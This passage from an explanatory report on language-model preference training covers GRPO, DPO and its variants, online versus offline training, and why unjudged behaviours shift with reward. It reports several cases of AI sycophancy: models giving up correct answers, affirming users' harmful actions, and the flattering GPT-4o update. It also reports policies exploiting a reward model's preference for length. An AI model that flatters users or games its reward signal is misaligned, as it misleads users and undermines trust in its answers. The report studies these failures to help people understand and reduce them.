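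If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so a group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives no signal. This is common on easy and very hard prompts. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the answers will be all right or all wrong in 66% of groups of four and 19% of groups of 16. Pairs have the same problem when a program does the scoring, because a pair needs one right and one wrong response. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, had to skip roughly half the mathematics problems in each batch for this reason.

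Scores from a reward model are almost never exactly equal, which creates the opposite problem. Suppose the four scores are 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01. The differences may well be noise, or reflect a slight preference for longer answers. Dividing by the standard deviation still turns them into advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1, the same as in the group where two responses were right and two were wrong. Subtracting only the average gives advantages of ±0.005, which stay proportional to the differences in score.

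The standard loss also divides each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a correct 100-token answer therefore gets five times as much weight as a token in a correct 500-token answer, and a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. Lanchantin and colleagues left this division out because it can bias training, and found the version that included it less stable.

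A closely related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each response with the average of the others in its group. In the first example, a response with a reward of 1 is compared with an average of 1/3, so its advantage is 2/3. These advantages are always G/(G − 1) times those found by subtracting the full group's average, so the two methods differ only in scale. Lambert treats many of these algorithms as recombinations of the same few parts.

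### How DPO does without a reward model

Direct preference optimization starts from the exact solution and reads it backwards. The solution gives the best policy for a known reward, but it also gives the reward for which a known policy would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging:

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

This doesn't seem to help at first, because nobody can compute Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

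P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( β · log [π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log [π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

The developer replaces π* with the policy in training and makes the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β · Δ)

where Δ is the log of how many times more probable the chosen response has become since the start of training, minus the same quantity for the rejected one. Computing it takes two responses, two models and no sampling. The reference model never changes, so the developer can compute its probabilities once and store them.

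The three-answer example confirms that the policy encodes the reward. At the solution for β = 1, log(0.117/0.02) is 1.765 for answer C and log(0.711/0.90) is −0.235 for answer A, and the difference of 2 equals the gap between their rewards. At β = 0.5 the difference in logs is 4, and multiplying by β gives 2 again.

The gradient is the one from the section on sampling: β · w times the direction that raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. The derivation now supplies the weight:

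w = σ(−β · Δ)

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so Δ is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight then shrinks as the policy learns that pair, as it does in reward model training.

The loss depends only on how much the probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one. It is the same whether the chosen response doubles in probability and the rejected one stays put, the chosen one stays put and the rejected one halves, or the chosen one halves and the rejected one falls to a quarter. The last case is common in practice. Kim, Bai and colleagues state the general result that, for each prompt, a policy can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor without changing the loss. The rest of the probability can go to any responses outside the data, and the loss does not determine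 which.

β also works differently here. To predict a label with 88% confidence, βΔ has to be 2. At β = 0.1, a common setting, Δ has to be 20, so the chosen response must gain on the rejected one by a factor of nearly 500 million. Spread over 200 tokens that is only about 10% per token, but it is still a large move. And although β comes from the weight of the KL penalty, DPO never samples from the policy to check how far it has moved. One hybrid method, HyPO, adds such a check. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes it, HyPO trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL term that it measures on fresh samples.

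### Variants of DPO

Researchers have published dozens of alternatives to the DPO loss. Four of the best known are identity preference optimization (IPO), KTO, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO):

| Method | Training data | Reference model | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Aims for a fixed gap, Δ = 1/(2β), and penalises overshooting it |
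| KTO | Single responses, each marked good or bad | Yes | Needs no pairs; borrows its measure of gains and losses from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value them |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Imitates the chosen response, as SFT does, with a small penalty on the rejected one |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Compares average log-probability per token and asks for a minimum lead |

With a single label per pair, nothing in DPO or reward-model training stops the gap Δ between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies from growing. IPO addresses this by setting a target for the gap. At β = 0.1, it widens the gap until Δ = 5 and narrows it beyond that. KTO suits products that collect a thumbs up or down on one reply at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) notes that ORPO and SimPO do away with the reference model. This saves memory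 but also removes the anchor that keeps the trained model close to the original.

Most of these papers report an improvement over DPO, each on its own models and data. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested DPO and 19 variants under identical conditions, using each method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model five times on grade-school mathematics. No variant was significantly better than DPO. ORPO came closest, with 53.9% accuracy against DPO's 49.8%. A paper that tested only one variant might have reported a difference of that size as a finding. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, at 38.2%.

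The ranking changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO was the best method tested, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO, and SFT, which had ranked first among the methods that train on fixed data, came last. Part of this change was due to formatting, because Li's scoring required answers in a set format and SimPO's 7-billion-parameter model produced exceptionally well-formatted ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.5 on a harder mathematics test that the models had not trained for.

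Li's experiment concerns questions with right answers, so it doesn't show which loss is best for tone or helpfulness. It does suggest that a developer should work on the data before comparing loss functions. Lambert gives the same advice, and considers the starting model and the data far more important than the choice among these algorithms.

### Fresh samples or fixed pairs

A more consequential choice is whether to train on fresh samples. In offline training, the developer collects all the pairs beforehand. In online training, the current policy generates new responses at every step, and a reward model or other judge scores them. PPO and GRPO are designed for online use. DPO is usually offline but can also run online, so researchers can separate the effect of fresh samples from that of the algorithm.

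Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta and New York University did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained it on real users' prompts with an open reward model, and separately on mathematics problems with a program checking the answers. In the offline runs the starting model wrote all the responses. In the others, they copied the latest parameters into the model that wrote the responses after every step, or after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks, here with GPT-4o as judge:

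| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | not run | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples helped a great deal, and DPO and GRPO performed about equally well with them. On mathematics, the differences among the four methods with fresh samples were within the margin of error. Refreshing the samples only every 10 steps kept nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval, though less of it on Arena-Hard, and it lets the developer generate all the responses for an interval in parallel.

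The chat results need some caution because responses grew longer during online training, and Lanchantin and colleagues think the policy was exploiting the reward model's preference for length. They limited the effect by choosing the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward. Online training on chat prompts alone also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. A model trained on chat and math prompts together avoided this drop, scoring 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

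### Why fresh samples help

One explanation is that a fixed dataset contains few examples of the responses that a much-improved policy would write, so the policy learns little from it about choosing between them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* presents a theorem that offline methods such as DPO need data covering every kind of response the policy might move toward, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage because it generates the rest itself.

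Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, work out how large the advantage of online training can be. Each round of online DPO moves the policy closer to the ideal policy, so the next batch of samples is more informative. If batches are big enough, every round shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor. The number of labels needed then grows with log(1/error), whereas in the worst case it grows with 1/error² for a learner restricted to the starting model's responses. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a few more rounds online, but can take a hundred times as many labels offline. The proof assumes a simplified policy and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards. More rounds won't remove the errors in a real reward model.

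Coverage may be only part of the explanation. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared offline DPO with iterative DPO, in which a reward model learns from the original pairs and then labels new responses over several rounds. Both methods started from the same labels, so the reward model couldn't add information about what people prefer. Iterative DPO still did better. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a larger reward model used in place of people, its average win rate rose from 41.2% after one round to 61.8% after two and 72.7% after three, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO.

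They attribute much of the difference to the separate reward model. A policy trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model, but it was consistently less accurate than the separate one at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses. This may be because DPO has more freedom to fit noise. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the DPO policy could memorise all of them, while a reward model built on the same network could not.

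To test this explanation, they kept the original responses but replaced the yes-or-no labels with a mixture of the label and the reward model's probability. If the reward model gave the chosen response a 60% chance of winning, the policy was no longer trained as if that response were certain to win. This raised the win rate of offline training from 63.3% to 68.0%, about half the distance to iterative DPO. Fresh samples presumably account for much of the remaining gap. The method took 1.55 hours, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO.

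### When fixed pairs do better

Online training relies on its judge throughout, so it suffers more when the judge is poor. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with some of the labels reversed:

| Share of labels reversed | Offline DPO | Offline, with the reward model's probabilities | Iterative DPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
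| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels reversed, they are barely better than coin tosses. Offline DPO learned almost nothing from them and performed about as well as the SFT model. Iterative DPO became much worse, because each round trained on the mistakes of a bad reward model. A 45% error rate is extreme, but 30% is not. If two raters each independently reversed the true preference 30% of the time, they would agree on 58% of pairs, which is about how often the raters in AttuneBench agreed about emotional conversations.

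*CroCo* (2026), which concerns preference training across languages, reports a case where offline DPO did better than online DPO. The same open reward model scored the responses in both versions. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. In offline training, the reward model labels the data only once, so the policy can't keep finding new errors to exploit. This fits the noise experiment, but it can't be the full explanation, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used an off-the-shelf reward model and online training did much better than offline. The reward model may have been less reliable in the languages that *CroCo* used.

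Online methods can also fail in more ordinary ways. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's version of GRPO reached 58.0% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 49.1% for DPO, but at 0.5 billion it was slightly behind DPO. Another variant of GRPO scored far below the untrained model, with 5.2% at the larger size and 0.15% at the smaller. Li didn't run online methods on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, where the ranking of the offline methods changed most.

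*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to write plans for another agent to carry out. The success rate was 0.21 with DPO and 0.18 with GRPO. The paper suggests that reward sizes varied greatly between instructions, so a few instructions could dominate GRPO's updates, whereas a preference pair records only which plan was better. The difference is nine instructions, which is weak evidence about the algorithms, but uneven reward sizes are a real problem.

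Developers often choose between the two methods based on cost. Online training needs a judge that can answer within seconds, thousands of times, so people can fill that role only in the smallest runs. Offline training can use expert labels that took months to collect, and the developer can repeat it with a different β or a different subset of the data without paying for new judgments. Lambert concludes that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in most controlled comparisons, but recommends that most newcomers start with DPO on pairs labelled by an AI judge.

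A middle course, used in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), is to sample a batch of responses from the current model before training starts, have them judged, and mix the resulting pairs with older data. The developer can then repeat the process with the updated model as long as each round still improves the responses according to a judge that didn't supply the labels.

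## Why behaviour that nobody judged can change

The exact solution to the training objective gives the ideal policy's probability for every response, so it also determines how often that policy will show any given behaviour, including behaviour that no judge considered. Shapira and colleagues used this to work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic, but their central result applies to anything measurable in a response.

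### The change as a covariance

Let g(y) be a number that describes some behaviour in response y. It could be 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, or the share of its sentences that contain a hedge. Write w(y) for exp(r(x, y)/β), the factor by which ideal training multiplies a response's probability before dividing by Z(x). Since Z(x) is the average of w under the reference model, the average of g after training is

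E_ref[g · w] / E_ref[w]

Subtracting the average before training, E_ref[g], gives

change in g = (E_ref[g · w] − E_ref[g] · E_ref[w]) / Z(x) = Cov_ref(g, w) / Z(x)

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive if they tend to be high together. So training makes a behaviour more common if it tends to accompany high-scoring responses, and rarer if it tends to accompany low-scoring ones. This happens regardless of why the behaviour and the score are related, and even if nobody meant to reward the behaviour.

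If β is large compared with the differences in score, the push is weak, and w is roughly 1 + r/β. The formula then simplifies to

change in g ≈ Cov_ref(g, r) / β

Similarly, as 1/β increases and the push towards higher reward gets stronger, the average of g changes at a rate equal to the covariance between g and the reward under the policy at that value of β.

Evolutionary biologists use the same relation to describe natural selection. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the trait's average changes from one generation to the next by its covariance with fitness, divided by average fitness. In preference training, exp(r/β) takes the place of fitness.

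### A user's error as a worked example

Suppose a user states something false, the reference model agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance formula becomes

change = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here p is the starting rate, m₁ is the average of w among responses that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the average of w among those that don't. If β = 1 and correcting responses score zero, m₁ is exp(0.5) = 1.649 and m₀ is 1. Z is 0.3 · 1.649 + 0.7 = 1.195, so the change is 0.21 · 0.649 / 1.195 = 0.114, and agreement rises from 30% to 41%.

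The table gives the results for other values of β, and for a model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time:

| β | Agreement, starting from 30% | Weak-push estimate | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.5% | 35.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 41.4% | 40.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 51.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 76.0% | 72.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 135.0% | 60.0% |

The weak-push estimate is close down to about β = 0.5, but at 0.1 it gives an impossible value. If training pushes hard, a modest difference in score can make a minority behaviour nearly universal, but it hardly affects a behaviour that was rare at the start until β is very small.

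### A feature that the reward ignores

In that example, the reward model gave higher scores to agreement itself. A behaviour can also change when it has no effect on the score. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and adds a caveat to 60% of its correct answers but only 20% of its wrong ones. Overall, 40% of its answers have a caveat. The reward model gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with or without a caveat.

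At β = 1, correct answers rise from 50% to 73%, and caveats rise from 40% to 49%. At β = 0.25, correct answers reach 98% and caveats 59%. Caveats became more common, even though nobody rewarded them, because the model already used them more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones.

The covariance is computed over the starting model's outputs, so the same reward model can have opposite side effects on different models. If another model added caveats mostly to wrong answers, the same training would make its caveats rarer.

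Caveats can't rise above 60% in this example, because training doesn't change how common they are among correct answers. The limit disappears if the reward model gives caveats even a small bonus of their own. It may well do so, because caveats help predict which answer the raters preferred.

### Why the behaviour has to vary

The factor p · (1 − p) is largest when a behaviour appears in half the responses, and zero when it appears in all or none of them. Training can therefore change a behaviour only if it varies among the model's own responses to a prompt. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is confident in its knowledge, whatever the user believes, is almost immune to this kind of amplification. The risk is greatest on questions where the model's answers already vary.

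The same factor determines how much the model can learn from the labels. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of responses and the developer samples two responses independently, the chance that exactly one of them shows it is 2 · p · (1 − p). That is 42% for a behaviour that appears 30% of the time and 2% for one that appears 1% of the time. Developers raise the temperature or sample more widely to get alternatives worth comparing, but this also makes unwanted behaviour vary more, so training can change it more.

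A rare behaviour can become common if training runs for many rounds. Some developers replace the reference model with the newly trained one after each round. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which concerns image generators, shows that the effects of the rounds then add up. With a fixed reward and ideal training in every round, K rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/K. In the example, one round at β = 1 raises agreement from 1% to 1.6%, but ten rounds would raise it to 60%. Keeping the original reference model throughout prevents this build-up.

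### Which labels create the tilt

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's preference for agreement to mixed pairs. A mixed pair is two responses to a prompt that contains an error, where one response agrees with the error and the other corrects it.

To see why only these pairs matter, suppose every labelled comparison for a prompt is between two agreeing responses or two correcting ones. Adding 5 to the score of every agreeing response would leave the loss unchanged. The labels could therefore show which agreeing response is best, but not whether agreeing is better than correcting. In a real network, the gap between agreeing and correcting scores would then depend on what the reward model had learned from other prompts.

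If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data is unlimited, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting responses is

average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing response. The gap of 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to raters who prefer agreement 62% of the time. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, ideal training at β = 1 exactly reproduces the raters' 62%. At β = 0.25 it takes agreement to 88%, far beyond what the raters' preferences would suggest.

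Raters may prefer responses that agree with the user, whether the user praises a policy or attacks it. A dataset with equal numbers of supporters and critics can therefore still teach the model to agree with users.

Many pairs in real datasets contribute little or nothing to the gap. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI model grade responses in three human preference datasets on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. The columns show how the preferred response compared with the other one:

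| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

These figures include claims that were true, where agreeing is the right response. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the datasets differed sharply. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the preferred response was the less agreeable one 2.3 points more often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters help explain such differences.

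### Mild wins and strong losses

A developer who measures the bias by counting how often the agreeing response wins can get the wrong sign, because the gap depends on the average of the log-odds, which grow without limit as the outcome becomes more certain.

Suppose 90% of agreeing responses are tactful, and each beats a correcting response 60% of the time. The other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of their comparisons with correcting ones. A 60% win rate corresponds to a score lead of 0.41, and a 1% win rate to a deficit of 4.60. The average is 0.9 · 0.41 − 0.1 · 4.60, or about −0.09, so agreeing responses score slightly lower on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing responses can have the lower average score at any win rate below 100%.

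Sycophancy falls, as the negative average score suggests it should, only when optimization is very weak. Starting from 30% agreement, ideal training at β = 20 lowers the rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Stronger optimization raises it, to 37% at β = 1 and 66% at β = 0.25, because training removes the fawning responses almost immediately and the tactful ones that remain score higher than the corrections.

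Shapira and colleagues describe another such reversal, in which most corrections score poorly but a few score exceptionally high. Weak optimisation therefore increases agreement. As β shrinks, the exponential weights depend more and more on the highest scores, so strong optimisation favours the exceptional corrections and agreement falls. To predict the effect of strong optimisation, a developer has to look at the whole range of scores in each group, and a small sample may miss the few responses that matter most.

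### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues estimated that the tilt occurs in roughly 30–40% of their prompts, which they made by adding pressure from the user to questions from public tests of factual knowledge. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer. One asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges an answer the model has already given.

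In one study, researchers sampled two sets of 64 responses to every prompt. For the first set, the model was instructed to support the user's view, and for the second, to put factual accuracy first. They scored all 128 responses with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons. The first set had the higher average score on a similar share of prompts for all three reward models, and on a slightly larger share when the user challenged an earlier answer.

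These reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. The 30–40% is an uncertain estimate of the preference for agreement itself, because the two instructions may have produced different styles. A reward model might prefer an encouraging tone to a critical one regardless of who is right, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts also have no factual answer, such as one asking for the model's favourite colour.

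They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts what optimisation does. They used best-of-N, for which a version of the covariance result holds exactly, without assuming ideal training:

change in g = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. Only the order of the scores matters. If every agreeing response outscored every correcting one, even by a tiny margin, best-of-4 would raise agreement from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

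Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting responses had scored higher on average, then applied best-of-N to a Llama 3 model that had been through SFT only. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

This result is less surprising because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners. But the test does show that a gap measured on one model's scripted responses carries over to another model's ordinary responses, which the theory doesn't guarantee. A PPO-trained version of the Llama model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. That fits the theory, but it is a single comparison between two existing models.

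Best-of-N seems a reasonable stand-in for ideal training, though not necessarily for a real training run. When Aouad and colleagues reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by exp(r/β), the gold reward grew with the number of comparisons in the same way as under best-of-N.

The reward models in these tests are old and small, but better ones still have the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 ranking, and found that sycophancy persisted. They could reduce some other biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal vector, but this did not work for sycophancy.

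Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, for which an AI judge tended to prefer sycophantic responses. Claude Opus wrote the scoring rubrics from instructions that did not mention sycophancy, but its rubric for social harmony still rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

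For each of 20 values, researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a rubric that rewarded the value, and another on a rubric that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. The models trained on the value had the higher rate for all 20 values. The average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. When the researchers used 20 values chosen at random, training on the value raised the rate relative to its opposite in some cases and lowered it in others.

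The behaviour moved in the direction the judge's preferences leaned, and moved further as training went on. But three points is a small shift, and the researchers had chosen the values to make a shift likely. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in ordinary training.

### Where the result stops applying

The covariance formula describes a policy that has reached the exact solution, which real runs only approximate. Some runs, such as the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, have no KL penalty. The formula then gives no finite stopping point, since the ideal policy would produce only the highest-scoring responses. How far a behaviour moves in such a run depends on when the developer stops training.

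The step from labels to scores assumes unlimited data and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the raters don't follow it, the scores can reverse their average preference. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores are 0.07 lower for agreeing responses.

They also give a limit on how far the score gap can fall below the average log-odds. Suppose all the preference probabilities on mixed pairs, real and fitted, lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by 5 percentage points on average. The gap can then be at most 0.05 / (0.1 · 0.9), or 0.56, below the average log-odds. If raters prefer agreement at the same rate in every mixed pair, that rate must exceed 64% to guarantee that the reward favours agreement. A weaker preference may still tilt the reward towards agreement,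 but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

The theory's most serious limitation is that it treats each prompt separately, although training a real network on one prompt also changes its responses to others. Blank and colleagues examined pairs in Olmo 3's preference data where one response endorsed a false premise and the other corrected it. The endorsing response was the chosen one in only 10.6% of these pairs, yet DPO on the preference data made the model more likely to abandon correct answers when users objected.

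## Agreement, length and confidence

If judges tend to prefer responses that show a certain behaviour, preference training should make that behaviour more common. Researchers have looked for this effect most often in agreement with the user, the length and style of responses, and how confident the responses sound. It is fairly easy to show that judges prefer a behaviour, but harder to show that preference training caused a model to adopt it, because few developers release the model from just before that stage.

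### Agreement in the labels

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and their accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

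"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data to see whether human labels could be responsible for sycophancy. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a logistic regression predicted the human choice from these features. The regression was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. More truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

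No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56% win rate corresponds to a score lead of only 0.24, but if every agreeing response had that lead, ideal training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreement by 11, raising the probability of agreement from 30% to 83%.

Newer work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which separated valid claims from invalid ones, makes the labels look less biased toward agreement. In Anthropic's data, when the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable response was preferred 14.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was only 3.4 points. Much of the apparent preference for agreement in Anthropic's data was therefore a preference for correct answers, though Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, with a larger margin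 for invalid claims. The researchers add that a preference for correct answers may not protect the model, since a dataset full of valid claims can still teach it a broad association between agreement and reward.

Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against the reward model that Anthropic had built for Claude 2. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses made the output less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeated mistakes and biased feedback both became more common. The two experiments started from different models, which may explain the difference. The reward model selected less sycophantic responses when the researchers added a request for truthful answers before the text it scored, so its original scores had left some room for improvement.

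### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

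OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed a focus on short-term feedback.

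Changing the weights of two combined signals can change which response scores higher, even if each signal's own scores stay the same. In a made-up example, the primary signal scores agreement with a mistaken user 0.5 lower than a correction, and the thumbs signal scores it 1.0 higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, agreement scores 0.35 lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.10 higher. Agreement starts to score higher than the correction once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight.

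Users who press these buttons are judging answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspected of encouraging sycophancy. The case is consistent with their suspicion but is not a clean test of it, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal.

The checks before launch failed for a related reason. A model trained on what users like will tend to do well in a trial that measures what users like. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the positive numbers.

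### Sycophantic replies and their users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts, where there is often no fact to check. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and counted how often the replies affirmed what the user had done or proposed to do.

The paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over two sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a difference of 48 points. The other set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled against the poster, so the human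 figure is zero by design. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these posts. Stanford's own summary, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), also links the 49% to these two sets.

A third set contained 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a signature, and the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. All these rates exclude replies that took no clear side. For the median model, only 1,432 replies to the harmful statements took a clear side, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all its replies to those statements.

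Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales:

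| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither a warmer tone nor the supposed source of the reply significantly changed these outcomes. The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. Each effect is the difference between two kinds of advice, so part of it may come from the critical replies making people more contrite. The researchers recorded intentions right after the exchange and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

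Participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, which is the important result for preference training. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, both in an imagined dispute and in the live chat. A developer who trained a model on these participants' ratings would have rewarded the replies that made them less willing to apologise. The experiments did not involve training a model on such ratings, so they show only that the incentive for sycophancy exists.

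### Was it the preference stage?

The most direct evidence against blaming preference training comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after every training stage. One test measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Another measured how often it sided with a user's stated opinion, with 50% being neutral. The third used requests for personal advice and counted replies that validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise.

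| Test | Model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
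| | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

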